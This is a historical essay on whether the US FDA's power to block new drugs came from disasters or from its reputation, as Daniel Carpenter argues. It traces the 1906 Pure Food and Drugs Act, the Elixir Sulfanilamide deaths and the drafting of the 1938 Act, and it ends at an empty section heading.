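# Reputation or disaster: how the FDA gained its power to block new drugs, and what that implies for government AI testing bodies

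## Two explanations of the FDA's power over new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, vaccines, medical devices and most foods. Its strongest power is over new drugs. A company may not sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the FDA has declared it safe and effective for its intended use. Scholars disagree about where this power came from. The usual explanation is that it came from two disasters. In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than a hundred Americans, and around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe and Australia. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues instead that the FDA's power came mainly from its own reputation, and that the disasters mattered largely because of how officials used them.

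The dispute also matters for the bodies that governments have since founded to test advanced AI models. If disasters create strong regulators, such a body may gain authority whenever there is a serious incident, but if Carpenter is right, it will gain little from one if nobody trusts it yet.

### What the FDA can do to a new drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug first gives it to healthy volunteers (phase 1), mainly to check for immediate harm. In phase 2, it treats people who have the target disease and watches for slower harm, such as kidney damage. Phase 3 is normally a randomized trial that compares the drug with a placebo or the best existing treatment. The company then submits its results in a "new drug application", and the FDA decides whether it may sell the drug. Carpenter, who described these steps in WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, called that decision the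 agency's "basic power". This process is an example of approval regulation, in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to permit or refuse the next step.

Very few American agencies can keep a product off the market before it is sold, as Carpenter (2007) pointed out in a draft introduction to *Reputation and Power*. Most can fine a company, seize its goods or order its factories to pollute less, but only once the company is in business and the product is on sale. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, reviewed the finished book in *Drug Kingpin* (2010), published in Issues in Science and Technology. He names two other agencies that can block similar products: the Environmental Protection Agency, which licenses pesticides, and a branch of the Department of Agriculture that oversees animal vaccines and genetically engineered plants. The FDA itself has no such veto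 over most foods or nutritional supplements.

The veto gives a fairly small agency great leverage. In spring 1987, the mere suggestion that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about the first major drug from Genentech, a biotechnology company, cut the firm's stock market value by a quarter overnight. The political scientist Keith Whittington describes this in Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, another review of Carpenter's book.

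### The disaster explanation

Scholars of regulation commonly hold that new regulatory laws follow crises. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin 2007) takes its statement of this idea from Lawrence Rothenberg, who traced it back at least as far as Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs. In Rothenberg's version, a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and "the outcry spurs elected officials to promulgate governmental regulation." The agency enters only at the end, when it receives the new power.

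Rothenberg presented the idea as an alternative to capture theory, the view that regulation tends to end up serving the regulated firms. Capture is the weaker rival explanation of the FDA's power. Carpenter observed in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010) that the drug industry and the American Medical Association, the main doctors' organization, strongly opposed many of the agency's new powers.

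The disaster explanation fits the outline of the FDA's history well. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 first required a safety review of new drugs before sale, and it passed within a year of the 1937 deaths. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required proof that a drug works and the FDA's explicit approval, and they passed within months after the thalidomide story reached American newspapers. Carpenter grants that this sequence has led many people to think "catastrophe itself is the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy."

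But the explanation covers very different events. Carpenter and Sin list a gas leak at Bhopal in India, a slow epidemic of birth defects, a report by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader on car safety, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*. The last two are publications, so somebody had to write them and somebody had to persuade the public that they described an emergency.

### Carpenter's theory of reputation

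Carpenter defines a reputation as a set of beliefs that an audience holds about an organization. An audience is any group whose opinion of an agency affects what the agency can do. The FDA's audiences include Congress, the courts, drug companies, scientists, doctors, patients and the general public, and their views of it can differ. Patients could regard the FDA as their protector while drug companies feared it as a policeman, and in Carpenter's account both images added to its power. Rimkutė (2022), in *Reputation and bureaucratic politics*, quotes his advice for explaining a regulator's behavior: "look at the audience, and look at the threats".

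He divides reputation into four sides:

- Performative reputation concerns results: whether the agency does its job competently and with enough force. The FDA suffered here in 2004, after it had been slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks.
- Technical reputation concerns expertise and methods. FDA reviewers built it partly by demanding randomized trials at a time when only some drug companies had begun to run them.
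- Procedural reputation concerns whether the agency reaches its decisions by fair and accepted steps. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab on thin evidence, outside doctors thought the process weak, and several major hospitals declined to prescribe it.
- Moral reputation concerns whether the agency protects people, shows compassion and keeps its distance from industry. AIDS and cancer patients attacked the FDA on this side in the 1980s, because they wanted faster access to medicines.

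An agency can rarely improve all four aspects of its reputation at once. Approving drugs faster for dying patients may make it look more compassionate but less rigorous.

The theory also distinguishes three forms of power. Directive power is the ability to give orders, such as telling a manufacturer to change how it makes a drug. Gatekeeping power is the veto over new products. Much of its effect is invisible, because when a company expects a refusal and drops a promising compound in phase 2, there is no FDA decision for newspapers to report. Conceptual power is the ability to shape a field's vocabulary and methods. For example, FDA officials established the three-phase sequence of trials, which regulators around the world copied. A former FDA official who reviewed the book for Asterisk ranks conceptual power as the most important of the three, but writes that no statute explicitly grants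 it to the FDA. An explanation of why Congress passes laws therefore does not account for this power.

Agencies turn reputation into law through what political scientists call bureaucratic entrepreneurship, in which officials draft bills, recruit allies and shape how the public understands events. According to Carpenter, the FDA and its allies in Congress did all of this around both disasters, and the agency also performed well when people were watching. Whittington puts less weight on trust and more on opportunism, describing officials who exploited each crisis to extend their reach. An agency that few people trust might still have skilled lobbyists, so evidence that officials worked hard for a bill is not by itself evidence that their reputation helped pass it.

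### What Carpenter concedes to crises

Carpenter also gives crises a role. Asked about the origin of premarket approval in 1938, he told WNYC Studios that the poisoning of the previous year "led to it most." Discussing the muckraking journalists who helped bring about the first federal drug law in 1906, he then added that crises of all sorts happen and that "you need both" a sense of crisis and an agency that people already trust, at least relatively.

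He also acknowledges that a crisis can build a reputation. In Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA*, he said the "most vivid event" in forming the agency's public image was FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal to let thalidomide onto the American market. The law professor Kathleen Boozang, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in 2012, also read it as arguing that the responses to a few drug crises contributed to both the laws and the FDA's reputation.

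Both sides accept that the disasters mattered. They differ on what would have happened if the same disaster had struck a country whose drug regulator had little standing. The disaster explanation implies that a similar law would still have followed. Carpenter's theory implies a weaker law, a law that gave the power to somebody else, or perhaps no law. The concession about Kelsey complicates his case. If the public learned to trust the FDA because of thalidomide, its reputation with them was partly a product of the disaster, and only trust that existed before the news broke can count as a separate cause.

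### Four questions inside the word "source"

Explaining the source of the FDA's power means explaining when a law passed, what it contained, which body received the power, and how the power grew afterwards. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation.

| Question | Disaster explanation | Carpenter's theory |
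|---|---|---|
| When did the law pass? | Soon after a disaster, while the public is angry | When a disaster finds officials with allies and a bill ready; their publicity helps to set the date |
| What did it contain? | A remedy for the harm that has just occurred | Provisions that officials already wanted, some of them unrelated to the disaster |
| Which body received the power? | No particular one | The body that Congress and other audiences already trusted |
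| How did the power grow afterwards? | In jumps, after further disasters | Between disasters as well, through rules, court rulings and the caution of firms; it shrinks if the reputation does |

The disaster explanation is strongest on timing. A strong law passed in a year without a disaster would count against it, and so would a comparable disaster that led to no new law. Carpenter's theory has more difficulty explaining why a respected agency's bill would sit in Congress for years and move only when people died, which is more or less what happened before both the 1938 and 1962 laws. That history fits his theory if officials and their allies turned a little-noticed event into a national scandal, but counts against it if the scandal grew without them.

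The two explanations differ more clearly in what they predict about the law's content. Thalidomide was a dangerous drug, yet the best-known provision of the 1962 amendments requires companies to prove that their drugs work. That provision is hard to explain by public anger over thalidomide unless someone already wanted it. Dated drafts of the legislation would help test this. They would support Carpenter's explanation if the main provisions appear in bills that officials backed before the disaster, and weaken it if legislators invented the provisions afterwards or wrote them over the agency's objections.

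The disaster theory does little to explain who received the power. Congress could respond to public anger by founding a new agency, making it easier to sue, or relying on a private body. In the 1930s, the American Medical Association was a serious private candidate. Since 1905 it had run a council that gave a seal of approval to drugs it considered safe and effective, and government regulators often relied on the council's analyses. Congress's choice of the FDA fits Carpenter's theory, but Congress may also have chosen the FDA because it was the government office that already enforced the drug law. Only cases with a real choice between candidates can distinguish the effect of reputation from that of incumbency. If a legislature gave a strong veto to a new or widely distrusted office, that would be evidence against Carpenter's theory.

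According to Carpenter, the 1938 Act gives the power to approve or reject a drug to the cabinet secretary who heads the relevant department. The FDA exercises that power because people expect the secretary, who is usually neither a doctor nor a pharmacologist, not to intervene. So which body decides depends partly on custom, and reputation can shape custom more than it can shape the text of a statute.

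Carpenter's theory should be most useful for explaining how the FDA's power grew after the law passed, but critics' best evidence against it also concerns that growth. If power comes from reputation, the two should fall together, and Carpenter says that both have declined in recent decades. Miller agrees that the FDA's reputation has declined but disputes that its power has. He points out that in the decade before 2010, Congress let the FDA dictate the wording of drug labels, require further trials as a condition of approval and impose restrictions that can sharply limit a drug's sales, while the agency's budget grew at an unprecedented rate. Asterisk reports that the share of Americans who thought the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 percent in 2000 to 36 percent in 2006. Carpenter could reply that the FDA's legal powers grew while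 its conceptual power declined, but to support this he would need a way to measure conceptual power that does not start from the agency's reputation.

### The charge of circularity

A historian who infers from the FDA's veto that Congress thought highly of the agency, and then explains the veto by that high opinion, has explained nothing. Carpenter's account is open to this problem, since he wrote in the 2007 draft that "Power supports the agency's reputation, and reputation feeds the power", and that reputation at times becomes a form of power itself. Such feedback may well be real, but it means that a historian who finds an agency both powerful and admired cannot tell which came first.

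Solving this problem requires evidence of the FDA's reputation that is independent of its power and predates it. Carpenter's archival work provides some of this evidence. He used more than 100 collections, including the papers of medical associations, drug companies and research hospitals, so he could read what the FDA's audiences themselves wrote about it.

Other researchers have tried to measure an agency's reputation without depending on one historian's reading. The conference paper *Measuring Bureaucratic Reputation* found little earlier effort to do this systematically. Some researchers now survey the people who deal with an agency. Luca Bellodi, according to Bocconi University, uses what members of parliament say about agencies in their speeches. Guo (2019), in *Ruling by Repute*, compared how American courts regard the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency, and found that a better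 long-term reputation goes with more rulings in an agency's favor. This is a correlation, and a court may think well of an agency because the agency brings it good cases.

The design that best avoids the circularity comes from a Belgian study that took its measures of reputation and outcome from different records. In *A reputational perspective on structural reforms*, Boon, Wynen and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to detect praise and blame in media coverage of 14 Flemish agencies between 2000 and 2015, then matched the results to a separate database of government reorganizations. Bad coverage made an agency more likely to be reorganized, up to a point beyond which the likelihood fell again. Good coverage made no difference. This casts doubt on the idea that a good reputation protects an agency from politicians, although avoiding reorganization is very different from gaining a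 veto over an industry. There is very little research on how reputation affects an agency's power, the outcome that matters most for the FDA. Boon and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 53 articles on the effects of reputation, of which three looked at autonomy and two at bureaucratic power.

Surveys are of little help with the early cases because modern opinion polling did not exist in 1906 and was only a few years old in 1937. The usable evidence for those cases is mostly what people wrote and said before the disaster, in letters, newspaper reports and testimony in Congress. Praise from a drug company or a hostile senator is stronger evidence than praise from an ally.

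The disaster explanation can also be circular. Scandals are so common that a historian can find one shortly before almost any law and name it as the cause. To test the explanation fairly, a researcher has to define in advance what counts as a disaster, for example by the number of deaths, and include disasters that no law followed.

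## The Bureau of Chemistry and the 1906 Act

The FDA began as a government chemistry laboratory with no power over products. The Department of Agriculture, founded in 1862, hired a chemist that August and assigned him to measure the sugar in grapes. His successors turned to fraud in food and fertilizer, and the office grew into the Bureau of Chemistry. In 1927 the department moved the bureau's enforcement staff into a separate agency, which was renamed the Food and Drug Administration in 1930. The agency could not block new drugs until 1938, so its early decades are a good place to look for independent evidence to test Carpenter's theory.

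### Wiley's chemists and their allies

Harvey Washington Wiley, a chemistry professor with a medical degree, ran the laboratory from 1883 to 1912. His staff tested foods for adulteration, the practice of cheapening a product with inferior ingredients, and published the results in parts between 1887 and 1902, in a report of more than 1,400 pages. Federal and state chemists in these years found watered milk, butter mixed with margarine, and "pure" lard that contained cottonseed oil.

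In December 1902 Wiley began testing preservatives on twelve volunteers from the department. They ate controlled meals with measured amounts of borax, formaldehyde and similar substances, while the chemists noted the effects. A reporter named them the "Poison Squad". In *Law and Politics at the Bureau of Chemistry* (2025), Dan Ernst quotes a coworker who recalled that Wiley's name was "a household word" and that newspapers covered his arrival in any city. The science was less settled than the publicity suggested. Doctors and chemists who testified to Congress around 1900 disagreed about whether borax did any harm. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (2006), the economists Marc Law and Gary Libecap found little evidence that manufactured food was causing widespread poisoning.

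Wiley used his fame to build a coalition. According to Swann's *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection* (2006), he brought together the General Federation of Women's Clubs, state food officials, the American Medical Association and the American Pharmaceutical Association. Swann was the FDA's own historian and wrote for the law's centenary, so his praise of Wiley should be discounted somewhat. Many of these allies also had their own motives. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union objected to the alcohol in patent medicines, which were heavily advertised remedies that anyone could buy without seeing a doctor. Doctors objected partly because the remedies competed with them. Lorine Goodwin's *The Pure Food, Drink, and Drug Crusaders, 1879–1914* counts women's groups among the most persistent campaigners for the law, many of them active in politics for the first time.

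The state chemists were divided. Their professional association and some state regulators firmly supported Wiley. Others feared that a federal law would make them redundant, and suspected that he was too close to certain manufacturers. In *The Politics of Purity* (1999), Coppin and High argue that Wiley did secretly ally himself with firms that stood to gain from regulation, and that he wanted the law partly to enlarge his bureau.

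Journalists gave the campaign its largest audience. From October 1905 to February 1906, Samuel Hopkins Adams published ten articles in Collier's on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines and the false promises made for them. He worked closely with Wiley while researching them, and the bureau supplied chemical analyses to groups that wanted more evidence. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about Chicago's meat-packing plants, appeared in 1906 and caused even greater outrage.

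Wiley's opponents provided some of the best evidence of his standing. The patent-medicine makers' trade association asked why, if the government could judge medicines, it should not also ban theological books that "Dr. Wiley" found misleading. American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad* reprints the joke, which works only if readers already knew who Wiley was and expected him to enforce the law.

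### Why Congress acted in 1906

Members of Congress had introduced between 100 and 200 food and drug bills since 1879 (counts vary). Rival producers had stopped many of them. In 1892, for example, a bill passed the Senate, but makers of cottonseed oil blocked it in the House because lard producers were using it against them. Makers of two kinds of baking powder fought over later bills, as did makers of "straight" and "blended" whiskey.

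Law and Libecap tested three explanations for the end of this deadlock. Under the public interest theory, consumers could not detect adulteration and needed expert inspectors. Under the producer advantage theory, some firms wanted a law that would hurt their competitors. Under the third theory, the main actors were officials who wanted larger agencies and journalists who wanted readers, who together stirred up public demand.

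Congress rarely recorded how individual members voted on the earlier bills. The economists found two usable Senate votes, one in March 1903 on whether to consider a very similar bill and one in February 1906 on the bill that became law. The share of senators voting yes rose from 32 to 71 percent. The economists used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes vote, to compare how the interests in each senator's home state related to his vote before and after Adams's articles.

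| Factor | 1903 vote | 1906 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Large patent-medicine industry | Against | No clear effect |
| Blended whiskey producers | Against | No clear effect |
| Straight whiskey producers | For | For |
| Many doctors | No clear effect | For, weakly |
| High temperance union dues (a stand-in for reform groups) | No clear effect | For |
| Republican senator | No clear effect | For, weakly |

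Law and Libecap concluded that all three theories explain part of the result. Senators from the straight whiskey states were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes in both years, which supports the producer theory. The temperance result supports the public interest theory. It appears only in 1906, so Law and Libecap attribute it partly to the journalists and their allies in the bureau.

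That last step is the weakest. The model includes no measure of Wiley's activity or of how many people read Adams, so the same pattern could come from anything else that changed between 1903 and 1906, such as President Theodore Roosevelt's new pressure on his party to support the bill. The two estimates for temperance dues also differ by only about one and a half standard errors, which could be due to chance. The economists call this a partial test of the third theory. Their legislative history supports the theory better, because it shows Wiley and Adams working together before the vote.

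The case still helps to separate the two explanations of regulatory power. The public outcry followed publications, some of which a government bureau had helped with. The law's main provisions also predated the outcry, since the 1903 bill already contained much of what passed in 1906. According to Law and Libecap, the bureau had become the obvious choice to enforce such a law by the mid-1890s, a decade before the scandal. These facts favor Carpenter's reputation explanation. But the timing of the law favors the disaster explanation, because two decades of work by Wiley had produced no general law until the public became angry.

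### What the Act allowed

Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drugs Act on June 30, 1906, and it took effect the following January. It banned adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from interstate and foreign trade. A drug listed in either of two reference books had to meet the standard given there or state on its label how it differed. Labels had to disclose eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine, and could not be "false or misleading in any particular."

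Officials could enforce these rules only after a product existed and, in most cases, had gone on the market. An inspector bought or collected a sample, and the bureau's chemists analyzed it. If the sample appeared to break the law, the secretary of agriculture notified the firm and offered it a hearing. The secretary could then send the case to a federal prosecutor, who had to bring it to court. The *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* set the maximum fine for a first offense in interstate trade at $200. Repeat offenders risked a $300 fine, a year in prison, or both. The government could also ask a court to seize and destroy the goods, but the owner could demand a jury trial.

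Imports were the exception. If officials judged a foreign shipment to be adulterated, misbranded or otherwise dangerous to health, the Treasury had to turn it away, with no trial.

Nothing comparable existed for drugs made in the United States. A company did not have to test a new medicine, show it to the government or wait for permission to sell it. The Act did not cover cosmetics, medical devices or advertising outside the label. It also did not mention factory inspections, though inspectors made them anyway.

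### Wiley against his superiors

Congress rewarded the bureau by raising its annual funding from $155,000 in 1906 to $963,780 in 1912. But the Act gave the final decision on prosecutions to the secretary of agriculture, James Wilson, who heard constant complaints from fruit driers, corn canners and flour millers about Wiley's campaign against chemical additives.

Their first major dispute, in January 1907, concerned new spirits that manufacturers flavored to taste like aged whiskey. Wiley said it was illegal to label them "whiskey". Wilson and his chief lawyer, George McCabe, disagreed, so Wiley took his equipment to the White House and spent two hours making the flavored spirits in front of Roosevelt. The attorney general took Wiley's side. Ernst writes that when a manufacturer complained, Roosevelt replied that Wiley had "the grandest political machine in the country."

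Two weeks after that ruling, Wilson placed enforcement under a board of three: Wiley, McCabe and a young chemist named Frederick Dunlap. The three agreed in about a third of their cases, and McCabe and Dunlap outvoted Wiley in the rest. Wiley then lost President Roosevelt's support as well. At a meeting about canned corn, Wiley said that the sweetener saccharin was extremely harmful, and Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him daily, replied that anybody who said so was "an idiot." In 1908 Roosevelt had Wilson appoint five distinguished chemistry professors to review such questions. They had better credentials than Wiley, and they approved a ketchup preservative that he considered dangerous.

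Wiley's popularity protected his job. When McCabe tried to remove him over an irregular payment to an expert witness, an ally in Congress held a hearing, the White House received many letters of support, and President William Howard Taft decided he could not dismiss Wiley. Little else changed, and Wiley resigned in 1912 to work for Good Housekeeping magazine. His reputation with the public and Congress had brought in money and kept him in office, but it did not give him control over decisions the law assigned to someone else.

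### The record in court

The agency suffered its greatest legal defeat in 1911, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. President Taft protested that the ruling cast doubt on more than 150 pending cases. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which banned false cure claims, but only if the government could prove that the seller intended to defraud.

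Sellers who believed in their own remedies, or could pretend to, were therefore hard to convict. The agency took the makers of Banbar, a weed extract sold as a diabetes treatment, to court. It showed that patients were dying on Banbar although insulin was available, but it lost because it could not prove fraud. Winning in court did not always stop a seller either. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), a speech about the law that replaced the 1906 Act, describes the owner of a laxative called Crazy Crystals, who lost in court at least 13 times and then moved his health claims from the label to the radio, where the agency had no authority.

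The agency had a much better record in cases that didn't involve cure claims. According to Swann, it won the vast majority of contested cases, and the government published more than 31,000 notices of actions under the Act during its lifetime. But the agency may have won so often partly because it chose its cases carefully. Fines were often only a little more than $50, and one of the agency's chiefs complained that some firms treated them as "a license fee for doing an illegitimate business."

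The agency could not frighten many firms, so it made itself useful to them. Law (2024), in *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era*, describes how the agency's chemists advised food manufacturers on preventing spoilage and certified the quality of their products. The Act did not require this. Firms accepted the help because the chemists knew more than they did, and Law treats it as an example of influence built on scientific reputation. This influence worked only where firms also gained from it. Makers of worthless medicines had no use for advice on quality, and the agency never brought them under control.

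### How strong was its reputation by 1933?

Two lawyers, Lauffer Hayes and Frank Ruff, studied the agency for a Harvard seminar. In *The Administration of the Federal Food and Drugs Act* (1933), they praised its "admirable esprit de corps" and reported that it had seldom needed to discipline its staff. Ruff had little reason to favor the agency, since his legal practice was mainly in the chain-store food business, which it regulated. They also thought enforcement was weaker because the agency had to take every case to court.

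State officials had also come to trust the agency, or at least to find it useful. From 1914 a federal office coordinated their work, and state and city inspectors held federal commissions that let them start cases under the national law. Some companies wanted the agency's supervision. A 1934 amendment let seafood packers pay for federal inspectors in their plants, and Law notes that shrimp packed under this arrangement carried a label naming the FDA. The packers must have believed the name would reassure buyers.

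The agency earned most of this standing by using legal powers it already had. Wiley had become famous before 1906 through research and publicity alone, but after that, people judged the agency by its inspections, seizures and court cases. Even the friendly advice came from an office that could prosecute, which government AI testing bodies without legal powers cannot do.

The Bureau's reputation had limits. Much of the public admiration was for Wiley personally, and it became an obstacle to fixing the law. Junod says that until Wiley died in 1930, nobody wanted to admit that the "Wiley Act" had serious faults, although regulators struggled with them daily. In the 27 years after 1906, Congress made only modest additions to the law, such as the Sherley Amendment and rules on package weights and canned food, and none of them let the agency examine a drug before sale.

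When officials began drafting a replacement for the Act in 1933, they kept its system of going to court. One of the drafters later explained that a licensing system run by an agency with broad powers of its own was not "politically possible", because the bill already gave the FDA so much discretion.

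## Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Congress replaced the 1906 Act five years and a day after the first bill to do so was introduced on June 12, 1933. David Cavers, a Duke University law professor who helped draft that bill, recounted the campaign in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939). He called himself "a biased judge" because he had worked to get the law passed, but he gave the dates and much of the wording of the main bills. These help to settle whether the FDA asked for the power to block new drugs before Elixir Sulfanilamide killed anybody or only afterwards.

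### The FDA's first bill

Early in 1933 Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, asked Rexford Tugwell, the new assistant secretary of agriculture and an adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt, to sign a routine letter about traces of lead arsenate on fruit. Tugwell sent it back, and Campbell went to explain it. According to Junod, Campbell then raised the other faults of the 1906 Act and left with permission to draft a replacement. Cavers gives Tugwell more of the credit. In his version, Tugwell already knew the popular books that attacked the food and drug industries, and he asked Campbell whether the old law was as weak as their authors claimed.

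FDA officials and Agriculture Department lawyers then wrote the bill with three outside lawyers, and most of the ideas came from the FDA. *Part II* of the FDA's official history lists what the agency wanted: binding standards for food, a ban on false cure claims, authority over cosmetics and medical devices, a clear right to inspect factories, and control of advertising, "among other items." Premarket review of drugs is not on the list.

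Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor and former New York City health commissioner, introduced the bill as S. 1944. He later admitted he had not read all of it, but he became its main champion. He died four days after Congress passed the final version, of an illness made worse by overwork.

Federal law forbade agencies to spend public money on influencing Congress about a bill, so the FDA instead put together an exhibit of products that the 1906 Act could not stop, including Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman, and Radithor, a tonic containing radium. A reporter called the exhibit a "Chamber of Horrors". Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter whom the FDA had hired to run public education, wrote a book under nearly the same name. *Encouraging a Broader Narrative of American Pure Food Legislation* (Gordon, 2015) describes how the exhibit also traveled to the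 Chicago World's Fair and the White House. So four years before the elixir, the agency was already skilled at using injuries to argue publicly for a new law.

### Why the bills stalled

The publicity was not enough to pass the bill. Food, drug and cosmetic firms operated in every congressional district, and many publishers feared that the bill would cost them advertising. Cavers found only one front-page story about the bill in the New York Times in five years, and it was about a disturbance in the Senate gallery. President Roosevelt supported the bill but never made it a priority. Opponents warned that the secretary of agriculture would become "Czar" of their industries and that Americans might need a prescription to buy aspirin.

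Groups that might have helped were lukewarm or hostile. The American Medical Association sent nobody to speak at the first hearings, in December 1933, and filed a complaint about the secretary's power to make rules. Consumers' Research, the most militant consumer organization, thought the bill too weak and demanded Copeland's removal as chairman because he gave health talks on radio programs that advertised yeast. National women's organizations were the bill's most reliable supporters. They disliked many of Copeland's compromises but worked harder after each one.

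In early 1934, Copeland made concessions in two new versions of the bill, S. 2000 and S. 2800. The Senate discussed S. 2800 for an hour that May and did not return to it. In January 1935 he introduced another version, S. 5.

Patent medicine makers attacked the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once, because it forced them to defend the product in court after court. Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, home of the Vick Chemical Company, proposed allowing only one seizure at a time in most misbranding cases. His exception for products "imminently dangerous to health" would not have covered a harmless but useless remedy such as Banbar. The Senate accepted his proposal 44 to 29 and passed the weakened bill in May 1935.

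The following year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which policed unfair business practices, blocked the bill. It already had authority over advertising and did not want to share it. The FTC had fewer scientists than the FDA and could do little more than order a dishonest advertiser to stop, but it had friends in the House, where several commissioners had once served. In June 1936 the House passed a version of S. 5 that left all advertising to the FTC. Copeland offered to give the FDA only the advertising that affected health, and the House voted this down 190 to 70. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, complained that in his 23 years in Congress nobody had lobbied harder on any bill than the commissioners had on this one.

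Copeland introduced another bill, also numbered S. 5, in January 1937, and the Senate passed it that March. The House had not acted on it when people began dying from Elixir Sulfanilamide that autumn.

### The deaths and the recall

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The mixture was 72 percent solvent and 10 percent drug, with flavorings that included raspberry extract, saccharin and caramel (Akst, 2013, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*).

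The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but did not test it on animals. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that selling an untested or even poisonous drug was not a crime. The company sent out 633 commercial shipments from September 4, along with 671 samples for doctors. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* adds that the label named no ingredient except sulfanilamide.

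Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported deaths to the American Medical Association on October 11. The association's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison and issued a public warning. The FDA heard about the deaths on October 14 from a New York doctor. When its inspector reached Tulsa, he confirmed that eight children and one adult had died. The victims had suffered kidney failure, and most had been in severe pain for one to three weeks.

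Massengill had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, but had not told them that it could kill. The FDA insisted on a second, stronger message and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. They read thousands of order slips and questioned the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after the Texas authorities had jailed him. Some druggists did not know their customers' names, and some doctors hid what they had prescribed. In South Carolina, an inspector followed local gossip to a lumber worker's grave and found a bottle of the elixir among the medicines his family had left there, as was the custom.

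The searchers recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons the company had made. Slightly less than six gallons had killed more than a hundred people, and Junod cites an estimate that the full amount could have killed over 4,000. State and local health officials, doctors, newspapers and radio stations helped, so the FDA's competence only partly explains the successful recovery.

The FDA could seize the drug only because its name was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case. The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, said that he did not feel "any responsibility on our part." Watkins killed himself. The company paid a fine of $26,000, the largest ever under the 1906 Act.

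### Had the FDA asked for premarket review?

Asterisk, summarizing Carpenter's book, reports that for some time before the deaths, the FDA had been seeking authority to approve drugs, but the bills Cavers describes contain no such request.

| Bill | Introduced | Rule for dangerous drugs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1944 | June 1933 | Illegal if they are or may be dangerous when used as labeled | Copeland replaced it after hearings |
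| S. 2000 | January 1934 | Illegal if dangerous when used as labeled | Copeland replaced it with S. 2800 |
| S. 2800 | Early 1934 | Much the same | The Senate discussed it for an hour |
| S. 5 (first) | January 1935 | Much the same, but also covered advertised uses | The House and Senate could not agree on advertising |
| S. 5 (second) | January 1937 | Much the same | The Senate passed it in March 1937; the House waited |
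| S. 3073 | Late 1937 | Company needs an official finding on safety before selling a new drug | The Senate passed it in May 1938 |
| H.R. 9341 | Late 1937 or early 1938 | Similar to S. 3073, but more complete | A House committee added it to S. 5 |

Every bill proposed before the deaths would have made it illegal to sell a dangerous drug, but none would have required a company to test its drug or wait for permission to sell it. The FDA would still have had to find the product on the market and take it to court. Cavers thought the disaster could easily have happened even if one of these bills had been law. Officials could then have seized the elixir because it was dangerous, without relying on its name.

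The drafters knew how to write a permit system, because S. 1944 contained one for food. Bacteria sometimes contaminated crabmeat and oysters at the packing plant, and the food reached customers too quickly for inspectors to catch it, so the bill let the secretary of agriculture require packers to hold a permit in such cases. The FDA had also been certifying batches of food coloring without authority from Congress, an arrangement that Cavers says had benefited everyone involved. The agency already practiced a form of premarket review, then, but did not ask to extend it to drugs.

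Officials may have wanted more than they asked for. Cavers wrote that a broad licensing system would "greatly augment consumer protection" if it were feasible, but his group had instructions to keep the existing system, and he doubted that anyone had yet solved the scientific problems of licensing. He also did not trace every change to the bills, some of which committees redrafted as many as ten times. Campbell's files could still contain a letter showing that the FDA privately hoped to review new drugs.

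But there is good reason to accept Cavers's order of events. Ballentine, writing in the FDA's magazine, says that the new-drug section was "added to prevent such tragedies." Junod also puts it after the deaths, and according to the FDA's official history, public outcry reshaped the drug provisions. The FDA has an incentive to claim that it foresaw the need for premarket review, yet none of these accounts makes that claim.

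Campbell's statement about the disaster supports the same conclusion. Ballentine quotes him asking for a law under which all medicines "shall be safe to use under the directions for use." The pending bill already had a rule of this kind. Copeland went further in S. 3073, which he introduced late in 1937. It would have banned the sale across state lines of any drug "not generally recognized as safe" unless the company held a notice from the secretary finding the drug "not unsafe for use."

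Cavers does not say who wrote S. 3073, but the FDA probably helped write it, since Copeland regularly consulted the agency about amendments, mainly through its head of enforcement, C. W. Crawford. This is consistent with a narrower version of Carpenter's argument. Congress could have responded to the elixir by banning one solvent, requiring companies to list every ingredient, or raising the fines. A general review of new drugs was a much more ambitious remedy, and somebody had to propose it while the deaths were still in the news.

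### How officials and their allies presented the deaths

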